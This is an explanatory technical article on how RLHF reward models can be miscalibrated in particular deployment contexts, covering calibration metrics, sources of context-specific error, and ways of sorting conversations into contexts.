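# Detecting when a reward model is miscalibrated in some deployment contexts

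## Reward models, calibration and contexts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some papers use "preference model" as a synonym for "reward model".

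A reward model's scores stand in for human judgement on responses that no person reads, so they should match that judgement. Developers usually check this with an average over a test set, but a good average can hide systematic errors in one context, meaning a recognisable kind of situation in which people use the assistant, such as debugging code or seeking relationship advice. To find such an error, a developer can sort deployment data into contexts, fit a small statistical model in each one to compare what the reward model rewards with what people prefer, and test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Researchers have studied each step, but no published work appears to have run all of them in sequence on a reward model.

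### How preference pairs become scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its pairs. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an assistant, saw two candidate responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first batch of data held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used that only to discard the weakest ones. They gave every remaining pair equal weight, so the labels show which response was preferred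 but not by how much.

To get from directions to magnitudes, the standard reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward difference. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.85 gives 70%, 2 gives 88%, and −0.85 gives 30%. The function on the right is the sigmoid, written σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

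Training looks for the scores under which the observed labels are most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the short derivation: multiply the probabilities of all the labels together, take the logarithm and change the sign. The result is the training loss,

loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

with the sum running over all pairs. Each pair then corrects the model with a weight of 1 − σ(reward difference), so a pair that the model already predicts confidently and correctly changes almost nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) places the largest corrections where the two scores are close. Strictly, the weight is larger still, approaching 1, where the model is confidently wrong.

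This correction rule explains why such models tend to be calibrated on their training data. Take a batch of pairs that the model cannot tell apart, in which people chose A 70% of the time. If the model predicts A with probability p, the labels for A push p up with a total force of 0.7 × (1 − p), and the labels for B push it down with a force of 0.3 × p. The two forces balance at p = 0.7. If the batch mixes two contexts that the model has not learned to distinguish, and people choose A at different rates in each, p settles at the overall rate for the batch.

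The formula also ignores ties, assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, and reduces helpfulness, safety and accuracy to a single number.

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding any constant c to the scores of all responses to one prompt therefore changes no prediction, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Scores of 2.00 and 1.15 give 70%, and so do scores of 102.00 and 101.15. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise* that the training loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses within each prompt all stay the same, whatever constant each prompt receives. Preference pairs alone therefore cannot teach a model whether its highest-scoring response to one prompt is better than its highest-scoring response to another.

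### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score, so it depends only on the sign of the reward difference. Calibration also depends on the size of the difference. If a reward model is calibrated, then among all the pairs for which it predicts an 80% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, they prefer it 80% of the time.

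The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, compute it for reward models in the standard way. They sort the test pairs into ten bins by the predicted probability of the favoured response. In each bin they take the gap between the mean prediction and the actual accuracy, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the pairs:

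ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean prediction_b|

An openly available reward model had a measured accuracy of 72.3% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.53% on English summaries like those in its training data. This means its predicted probabilities differed from its observed accuracy by about 14.5 percentage points on average.

A reward model can rank responses well and still give bad probabilities. For example, multiplying every score by 3 leaves the rankings and accuracy unchanged, but moves a prediction of 70% to 93%. If 70% was right, the new model is badly overconfident. Conversely, a model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. It is perfectly calibrated if the two responses appear in random order, but useless for choosing between them.

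Accuracy and calibration mostly improve together in published results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is labeled as better. The baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an accuracy of 69.56% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.72%, while the paper's best reward model reached 90.90% and 5.18%. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2, where reward models pick the best of four responses. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following. They suggest that a small mistake in those tasks can make the whole answer wrong, which makes a model's confidence a poor guide to correctness.

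A scale error that is uniform across contexts is easy to correct. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a × margin + b) matches the observed accuracy. It fits them to its reward model's score margins on half of a benchmark, and the ECE on the other half was under 3%. But a and b are pooled estimates, fitted to all contexts together, so the correction is only reliable in a given context if the pooled fit holds there.

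Calibration is difficult to measure because a prediction of 70% should match a rate, but a single label is either 0 or 1. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) estimates the rate directly by averaging several annotators' labels for the same pair. When each pair has only one label, the rate can only be computed over a group of pairs, so the measured calibration depends on which pairs are in the group.

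### The calibration plots of 2022

Bai and colleagues held out 35% of their data to get good statistics. They grouped the held-out pairs by reward difference and plotted their reward models' accuracy at each difference, alongside the curve that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with them a little more often than the scores implied. The plot for these models pools both kinds of conversation, so it doesn't show whether the underconfidence came from only one of them.

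The plots mattered because the same scores then served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that one can trust the scores as probabilities "at least on-distribution with the training set", for users whom the crowdworkers represent well, and for scores within the range the plots cover.

Reinforcement learning makes the last of these conditions harder to meet, because it is designed to steer the policy towards responses that score higher than most of the training data. When the researchers restricted the test to pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Their final reward model was right on 74% of pairs from the original assistant, 70% of pairs from an assistant that picked its best-scoring draft, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The model could lose accuracy and still be calibrated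 if good responses are harder to tell apart, as long as its predicted probabilities move closer to 50%. Crowdworkers' comparisons of policy snapshots taken during training gave more direct evidence of miscalibration. The improvement they reported did not match the improvement that the scores predicted, and the researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the kind of responses the model had to score.

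### How a pooled figure hides a bad context

Pooling can go wrong even on the training distribution. In an invented example, a reward model predicts for each of 10,000 pairs a 70% probability that people will prefer the response it scores higher. Coding makes up 90% of the traffic and relationship advice the other 10%.

| Context | Pairs | Predicted | People agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9,000 | 70% | 6,480 (72%) | 2 points too low |
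| Relationship advice | 1,000 | 70% | 520 (52%) | 18 points too high |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 70% | 7,000 (70%) | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero even though, in relationship advice, the model's confident choice is hardly better than chance. Thies and colleagues make the same point with two different weather forecasts that both give a 30% chance of rain. It rains on 20% of the days after one and on 40% of the days after the other, so 30% is right on average but wrong for each forecast.

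Ordinary training can produce the numbers in the table. A model that does not distinguish the two contexts learns their weighted average, which is 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 52% = 70%.

Splitting the data by context does little good if the gaps are then averaged. Weighted by traffic, they come to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6 points, which would compare well with most of the published figures above. The 18-point gap appears only when someone looks at relationship advice separately. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. Measuring accuracy in each context is not enough either, because a drop from 72% to 52% could just mean that people disagree more about relationship advice. A model with 52% accuracy there would be calibrated if it predicted 52%, but this one predicted 70%.

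Real reward models are better calibrated in some settings than in others. In tests by LeVine and colleagues, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose to about 20% when the summaries were in French, Spanish or German.

### Three faults that share a name

Papers use "miscalibrated" for at least three faults, and the reward model's purpose determines which of them a developer should worry about.

| Fault | Ranking two responses | Reinforcement learning | Selecting data across prompts |
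|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | No harm | Harm if the error differs between contexts | Harm if the error differs between contexts |
| Wrong weight on a feature, such as length | Harm if the responses differ in that feature | Harm | Harm |
| Scores not comparable between prompts | No harm | No harm in theory | Harm |

Wrong probabilities leave the order of two responses alone, so someone who only wants the better of two drafts loses nothing. Reinforcement learning is different because it uses the size of the reward difference. The usual objective is to raise the score while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives its exact solution:

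best policy(y | x) ∝ starting policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The left side is the probability of response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward difference of d multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(d / β). Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can correct a scale error by adjusting β if the error is the same in every context. No single β can correct the error in the invented example above, because it differs between contexts. At β = 0.1, a prediction of 70%, which is a reward difference of 0.847, multiplies the odds by about 4,800. The actual rate among people in relationship advice, 52%, corresponds to a difference of 0.080 and would multiply the odds by about 2.2. The policy would almost stop giving one of the two responses, even though people barely prefer the other. Real training runs stop short of this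 optimum, so the numbers indicate the direction of the damage better than its size.

A wrong weight on a feature does more harm, because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for every extra 100 words, but people in some context do not care about length. If two answers are equally good and one is 200 words longer, the model predicts that people will prefer the longer one 73% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. If the shorter answer is better by 0.6, the model still scores it 0.4 lower. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, since multiplying by a positive number keeps the order. The error may also not show in a calibration plot, because the model is overconfident when it favours the longer response and underconfident when it favours the shorter one, and these errors may cancel in a bin that contains both kinds of pair. In reinforcement learning,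 the policy can lengthen all its responses, so a bias that decides few test pairs can affect everything the assistant writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists length bias as a standard limitation of reward models and says that developers must remove it explicitly.

The last fault is that the spread of a reward model's scores varies from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. In the formula above, adding a constant c multiplies the probability of every response to the prompt by exp(c / β), and this factor cancels because the probabilities have to sum to 1. Differences in spread do not cancel. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts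 the plot was far from a straight line, and by different amounts. They call this miscalibration and correct it by replacing each response's score with the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Training on the corrected reward improved helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger language model. The correction uses no human labels, so a reward model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still disagree with people on every pair.

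The constant does decide the outcome in filtering, when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts with four responses each, all with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Keeping the top 30% by raw score gave sets with a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the mean score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but it lowered the mean rating of the selected sets for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the constants carried useful information on this data set, even though preference training does not determine them. That information did not transfer well to a related data set, where a score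 threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of the original data kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models.

They also trained matched pairs of models in which one model learned to match each prompt's average rating. That model selected better responses than the other, by 0.118 points at the larger of two sizes, although it was slightly less accurate on pairs of responses (75.3% against 76.1%). It is still unclear whether better selection leads to a better assistant, since a preliminary fine-tuning comparison found no difference between raw and adjusted filtering.

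*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes a language model judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over 5,000 prompts, mostly because it could tell which prompts tended to get good responses. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and using the judge's scores to choose the best of four responses gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have given.

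## Why and when the error differs by context

A reward model learns a single scoring function from a mixture of conversations. That function can fit a context worse than others because the training data contain few examples like it, because a feature that predicts preference elsewhere does not predict it there, or because people's preferences depend on something the prompt leaves out. The scale of the scores can also vary from prompt to prompt. Most experiments on these causes measured accuracy, so conclusions about calibration often require a further inference.

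### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues machine-translated posts, summaries or both into French, Spanish and German to test the reward model on text that differed from the English posts and summaries in its training data. The table gives averages over the three languages.

| Post (the prompt) | Summaries (the responses) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
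| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt accuracy and calibration more than unfamiliar prompts did. When only the summaries were translated, accuracy fell by 6.6 points and calibration error rose by 5.5. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell only from about 87% to 86%, even though it made more mistakes. Translating only the posts lowered accuracy by 2 points and improved calibration.

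In a second test, the researchers inserted, deleted and replaced random words with increasing probability. Under mild corruption, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. Under heavy corruption, confidence also collapsed, and calibration was better than on unaltered English. Results on the translated text were roughly like those at a 15% corruption rate. If real traffic follows the same pattern, overconfidence is most likely in contexts where accuracy drops but the text still looks familiar enough to keep the model confident.

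That condition is doubtful. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random word changes resemble any real shift, and they note that the original label may no longer be right for a heavily garbled response. The labels may not fit the translations either, since they came from people who had compared the English originals. The study also covered only one small model and one task.

It included a simple detector for unfamiliar pairs, which needs only the two scores:

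S = −log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A high S means both responses have low scores, which the detector treats as a sign of unfamiliar text. A randomly chosen pair with everything translated had a higher S than an ordinary pair 77% of the time, against 50% by chance. With only the posts translated, the figure was 63%. But adding a constant c to both scores changes S by −c, and preference training does not determine the constant for each prompt. A context can therefore look unfamiliar just because its prompts have low constants.

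Later work found that the people who give the labels and the language models that write the responses can be unfamiliar too. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, turned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, into a reward model 25 times, each time using a different subset of the same preference data. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other 5, and all the pairs from one person stayed together. This let the researchers measure how much the model's success on a pair depended on having seen it:

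memorisation = mean P(human choice), pair in training data − mean P(human choice), pair held out

They applied the method to two data sets. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, with responses from 21 language models. The English part of Community has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and all of its responses come from the same model.

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned the style of the models that people usually liked. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when someone preferred a response from one of the less popular models. In Community, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in their command of English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them were recruited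 in a second round. A developer who finds a gap in one context should check who labelled the data there, because the gap may have little to do with the subject of the conversations.

Unfamiliar prompts may also matter more than the 2023 figures imply. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that RewardBench 2 reports that performance dropped markedly after prompts similar to those in common training sets were removed.

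### Features that stop signalling quality

A reward model can misjudge responses even in a context with plenty of training data if a feature means something different there. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and receives a superficial outline in bullet points. If lists often accompanied thorough answers in the training data, the reward model will have learned to score lists highly, and it will do so even when the student needs an essay with a connected argument.

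A short calculation gives the cost. Suppose the model's score is q + a × s, where q tracks quality correctly, s measures how list-like a response is (shifted so that its average is zero), and a is the weight learned in training. In a context where s has nothing to do with quality or with the model's other errors, the mean squared error grows by

a² × Var(s)

In a context where lists do signal quality, the same weight reduces the error. No single value of a suits both contexts, and training on the mixture pulls a toward the value that suits the context with more pairs.

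Gupta and colleagues prove two related results about reward models that compute a weighted sum of n fixed criteria. They call a criterion relevant if its covariance with the true reward is substantial, and spurious if that covariance is close to zero. Their first theorem shows that a model with k spurious criteria among its n has a larger mean squared error than a model with n relevant criteria, because it has k fewer useful criteria. This requires each relevant criterion to provide information the others don't, since a duplicate would help no more than a spurious criterion. The theorem also assumes the best possible weights for the new context. A deployed reward model keeps its old weights, so it also has the additional error given by the formula above.

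The second theorem is that for any finite list of criteria, some true reward is uncorrelated with all of them. Every weighted sum of the criteria then predicts that reward no better than assigning the same value to every response. The proof constructs such a reward mathematically, so it doesn't show that any real group of users has preferences like that. A neural reward model can also combine features in ways that a weighted sum of fixed criteria can't. Gupta and colleagues present the theorems as insight into how fixed criteria fail and do not claim to refute the performance of such methods in practice.

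Their remedy is to have a strong language model write new criteria for each prompt and score the responses against them. This method scored 2.1% higher on RewardBench than the previous best language model that judged responses without task-specific training. RewardBench measures accuracy, so we can't tell from this result whether calibration became more even across contexts.

Verhoeven and colleagues provide evidence that reward models rely on such features. They used language models to annotate every response for 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion, refusal and flattery. They then trained a small neural network to predict how well a reward model would do on a pair of responses, using the differences between the responses and information about the users and conversations. On unseen pairs, the network's predictions explained 52% of the variation in reward model performance in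 PRISM and 38% in Community.

Length and complexity were a large part of the explanation. The reward models easily handled unseen pairs in which people preferred the longer or more complex response, but they tended to get pairs with the opposite preference right only after training on them. In PRISM, the preferred response in the most memorised pairs was often brief, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models generalised to pairs where people preferred the response that complied with the request, but memorised those where people preferred a refusal.

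This would produce errors in contexts where people want short answers or where the assistant should decline. A reward model that has memorised the exceptions will look well calibrated on its own training pairs, so developers need to check calibration on unseen pairs, preferably from people who contributed nothing to the training data.

These results call for some caution, partly because the researchers held each pair out only five times, which makes the estimates for single pairs noisy. They also used a model with only a billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. More importantly, the results are associations. Long responses differ from short ones in many ways, so establishing that length itself moved the scores would require controlled edits that change length and hold other features as constant as possible.

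### Scores that depend too little on the prompt

A reward model can achieve a low training loss while making little use of the prompt if features of the response alone, such as length, style and formatting, predict the labels well enough. *RRM* (2024) identified this as a general problem of standard training, which often fails to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from artefacts that do not.

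The correction rule from the previous section explains how the error comes to differ by context. Suppose one response is fluent and the other is garbled, so anyone could choose between them without seeing the prompt. Once the model gives the fluent response a 95% chance of being preferred, further corrections have a weight of at most 0.05, so the model can learn almost nothing from the pair about how a response relates to the prompt. If much of the training data looks like this, the model may never learn that relationship well, and it will fail in contexts where both responses are fluent but only one answers the prompt.

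Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, show that training is vulnerable to subsets of data in which the quality of a response depends only weakly on what came before it. Such pairs encourage the reward model to ignore the prompt, and accuracy falls. The researchers add a term to the training objective that rewards the model for using the prompt. It is a conditional mutual information, a measure of how much the prompt reveals about the score once the response is known. The standard definition is

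I(prompt; score | response) = H(score | response) − H(score | prompt, response)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the prompt and the response, so nothing is uncertain once both are known. The way to increase the quantity is to make the score of a given response vary more when the prompt changes.

A model trained only to increase this quantity could do so by adding a different constant to its scores for each prompt, which changes no predicted preference. Training therefore still needs the ordinary preference loss for the model to learn which responses suit which prompts. Liu and colleagues report that their reward models scored responses more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, both on data like the training set and on unfamiliar data, and that RLHF with these models produced better-aligned policies.

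Other methods address the same problem. *RRM* adds training pairs that contain responses written for other prompts, to balance the artefacts between preferred and rejected responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits each score into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) represents a response as the sum of a component that reflects the intention behind the prompt and a component of context-free artefacts, and trains the reward model to favour responses that match the intention.

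Reward models can neglect the prompt when they score a response. LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence fell less than they expected even when every word of the prompt was random. More recent models do better on crude tests. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attached responses to the wrong prompts, 94 to 97% of responses scored higher with the original prompt than with any substitute, compared with the 20 to 25% expected by chance. So current models do detect when a response belongs to a different question, but that is much easier than detecting that the prompt calls for a short answer, or an answer for a child.

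### Preferences that reverse with the user's purpose

Even a reward model that interprets the prompt correctly can lack the information it needs to rank responses. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) uses the question "Why is the sky blue?" as an example. A scientific explanation and one a five-year-old could follow are both good answers, and which is better depends on who is asking.

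Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the people who ask this question are parents, whose preferences correspond to a reward difference of 2 in favour of the simple answer. The other 40% are students, for whom the difference is −2. Parents then choose the simple answer 88% of the time and students choose it 12% of the time, so the overall rate is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 12% = 58%. A reward model that is given the question but not who asked it can do no better than predict 58%. This is correct for the group as a whole, but 30 points too low for parents and 46 points too high for students. If the same model scores responses for a parenting app and a homework app, it will underestimate the preference for the simple answer in the first and overestimate it in the second. Information that influenced a label but is missing from the model's input is called hidden context, and it limits what can be confirmed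 with human labels.

Pitis and colleagues separate two sources of error. Let c be the user's actual purpose and ĉ the purpose that the reward model assumes. Write Δ for the true reward difference between two responses and Δ̂ for the model's estimate, with a subscript for the purpose. Then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The total error is at most the error the model would make if given the correct purpose, plus the change in its estimate from using the wrong one. In the example, suppose the model's estimates are exact for both groups when it is given the correct group, but it treats a student as a parent. The first term is then 0 and the second is |−2 − 2| = 4.

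The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples to test how well models use a stated purpose. Each example has a prompt, two responses and two alternative purposes, and the preferred response depends on the purpose. Without a stated purpose there is no right answer, so accuracy has to be near 50%. Each purpose is either a one-sentence criterion, such as a request for a formal and technical tone, or a description of the user's situation.

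| Model | No purpose given | One-sentence criterion | Description of situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52% | 88% | 77% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Mistral RM, trained on reversals | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| People (100 examples) | – | 97% | 95% |

The models that had not trained on reversals lost 10 to 15 points when they had to infer the criterion from the user's situation, while people lost only 2. Deployed assistants probably face something closer to this harder version, since users tend to describe their circumstances and rarely say how to grade the answer. The model trained on reversals closed the gap, but GPT-4 Turbo had written the test examples in the same way as the training data.

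Models also sometimes ignored explicit instructions. Pitis and colleagues took conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and added a criterion that asked for low-quality responses and told the model to give them higher ratings. A model that followed it would disagree with the original human choices most of the time. UltraRM's agreement with those choices fell only from 77% to 72%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 39%.

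In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo labeled the same test set from the point of view of each of five invented users, based on their profiles. Without a profile, the reversal-trained model's choices matched these users' labels 65%, 78%, 31%, 37% and 53% of the time. The model had clear default assumptions that suited one user and went against two of the others, but the pooled figure of 53% looks like guessing. Average agreement rose to 80% with the full profiles, and to 76% with profiles that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of each user's preferences.

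Guessing a purpose from a single conversation worked less well. On Chatbot Arena, the reversal-trained model was 77% accurate without added information and 78% accurate when GPT-4 supplied a plausible purpose after reading the prompt and both responses. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 91%. Some of this gain may have come from the purpose revealing the person's choice. Still, the comparison suggests that the larger obstacle for this model was finding out what the user wanted, and making the reward model better at applying a criterion can't overcome that.

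Real preference data contain such cases too. Verhoeven and colleagues examined the PRISM pairs on which the reward models did moderately well, whether or not the models had trained on those pairs, and found politically charged topics where the better response depends on the user's views. A predicted probability close to 50% may be appropriate for those pairs if the model has no information about the user.

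### Score scales that vary by prompt

A reward model could weigh every feature sensibly and still be overconfident in some contexts, because the size of its score differences varies between contexts. The training loss contributes to this by rewarding larger differences. If a pair appears with a single label, its loss is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. The loss is 0.31 at d = 1, 0.05 at d = 3 and 0.007 at d = 5. It never reaches a minimum, so if the model can recognise the pair, increasing d always lowers the loss. The loss discourages a larger d only when similar pairs have conflicting labels.

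Verhoeven and colleagues measured this effect. People in PRISM had scored the responses, so the difference between two scores indicates how strongly a person preferred one. The predicted probability of the human choice rose steadily with preference strength on training pairs, but strength made almost no difference on held-out pairs except at the extremes. The training objective for PRISM used these strengths directly, which could explain part of the result, but strength was also a dominant predictor of success on the training pairs in Community, where the objective did not use it. The models had used their capacity to widen the gaps between responses that were already easy to tell apart, and this did not generalise to new pairs that were equally easy. A scale that fits conversations like the training data may therefore be wrong elsewhere. The score-against-rank plots in *InfAlign* also support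 this, since the spacing of the scores differed from one prompt to the next.

A reward model's average score also differs between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a data set of rated responses, the share was 34 to 64% for six reward models and −1% for the human ratings, which is zero apart from sampling noise. The models' average scores varied by prompt even though people saw no difference in average quality. On the older HelpSteer data, where people did rate responses to some prompts higher on average, the share was 26% for the human ratings and 45 to 65% for the 18 models and judges tested.

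The researchers then replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the responses again. Scores still clustered by the original prompt, so much of the clustering must come from the responses themselves. But the differences in average score between prompts were now nearly unrelated to human judgement. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and people's average rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 for the six reward models to between −0.03 and 0.15. Without the prompt, the models could not reliably identify which questions had received good answers, though some of the drop could be because the fixed instruction is an unusual input.

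Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2 at the median length. All 17 reward models and open judges they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings of the two halves did not differ detectably. When they included multi-turn conversations, the gap grew to between 0.21 and 0.73. Dividing the prompts by topic moved the averages by less than 0.15. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring responses as training data would therefore tend to discard long conversations, even if people liked the answers in them. A calibration check on preference pairs could not reveal this error, because detecting it requires ratings of single responses that are comparable between prompts.

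### Low accuracy and miscalibration

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, which varies greatly with the kind of test. In experiments by Pitis and colleagues, Mistral RM's accuracy was 89% on a set of pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, 82% on RewardBench, 78% on Chatbot Arena and 51% on the reversal examples without a stated purpose. The low accuracy on the reversal examples does not mean that the model is worst calibrated there. Each response is preferable under one of the two purposes, so no model could be expected to do better than chance without knowing the purpose, and a model that predicted 50% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated.

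The two measures can even move in opposite directions, as they did when LeVine and colleagues translated only the posts.

How accurate a reward model could possibly be depends on how much people agree. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65% between annotators who compare the same two responses. Suppose that each annotator independently picks the more popular response in a pair with probability m. Two annotators agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², and setting this equal to 65% gives m = 77%. If m varies from pair to pair, the average can only be lower. So even a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's choice at most 77% of the time. The general formula is

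highest possible accuracy = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

and for an agreement rate of 55% it gives 66%.

The invented figures below show why a developer needs more than the accuracy column. "Average prediction" is the average probability the reward model gives to the response it scores higher.

| Context | Annotators agree | Highest possible accuracy | Actual accuracy | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
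| Feedback on poems | 55% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Travel planning | 55% | 66% | 62% | 80% |
| Tax questions | 80% | 89% | 62% | 62% |

A benchmark would give all three contexts the same score. On poems, the reward model is close to the limit, and its average confidence is right. On travel planning, it ranks responses equally well but is 18 points overconfident. Rescaling the scores in that context could correct this. On tax questions, its average confidence is right, but it misses much of what people agree on, and rescaling would not fix that.

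## Dividing deployment data into contexts

Deployment data arrive as millions of unsorted transcripts, so a developer has to sort them into contexts, such as poems, travel plans and tax questions, before comparing the reward model's errors across them. If a context is too broad, averaging can hide a large error in one part of it, and if it is too narrow, it contains too few labelled pairs to measure the error reliably.

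The developer can sort deployment data by product metadata, use a classifier to assign categories from a fixed list, group texts by similarity, or have a language model name and merge groups of similar texts.

### Metadata and fixed categories

The simplest way to divide conversations into contexts is by metadata the product already stores, such as the user's language, the personality the user has chosen for the assistant, or the system prompt, which contains the app developer's standing instructions. Sorting by metadata takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It can also separate conversations in which users write the same thing. If a parent using a parenting app and a student using a homework app both ask why the sky is blue, any method that reads only the question will group them together, but sorting by system prompt can separate them.

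For a general assistant, metadata is too coarse, because the same system prompt covers conversations as different as debugging code and coping with bereavement. The developer can instead write a list of categories and have a language model classify each conversation. A fixed list makes it easy to compare one month with the next. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system of that name that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations with its assistant, Claude. Before the 2024 US elections, they had a small model judge whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, and analysed only the ones that did.

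Classification errors usually make a gap look smaller than it is. In the first section's invented example, the reward model was 18 points overconfident in relationship advice and 2 points underconfident in coding. If 20% of the conversations classified as relationship advice are really about coding, the measured gap is 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 2 = 14 points.

A fixed list also contains only the categories its author thought of, and a classifier that has to choose one will misclassify conversations that fit none of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of classifying every user's attitude to running. The model might label someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity. Anthropic recommends an explicit "n/a" option. In the appendix's pilot project, Anthropic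 withheld all answers to one question from a research group at Oxford, because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

### Grouping texts by similarity

Clustering finds groups without a prepared list. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the vectors into k groups:

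1. Choose k and place k centres, for example on randomly chosen vectors.
2. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes group.

For example, the algorithm might start with centres at 1 and 2 for the one-dimensional points 1, 2, 4, 10 and 11. In the first round, only the point 1 joins the first centre, so the second centre moves to 6.75. The point 2 is now closer to the first centre and switches to it, and the point 4 switches in the next round. The algorithm stops with the groups {1, 2, 4} and {10, 11}.

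Every step lowers the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres or leaves it unchanged:

total = Σ ‖x − centre of x's group‖²

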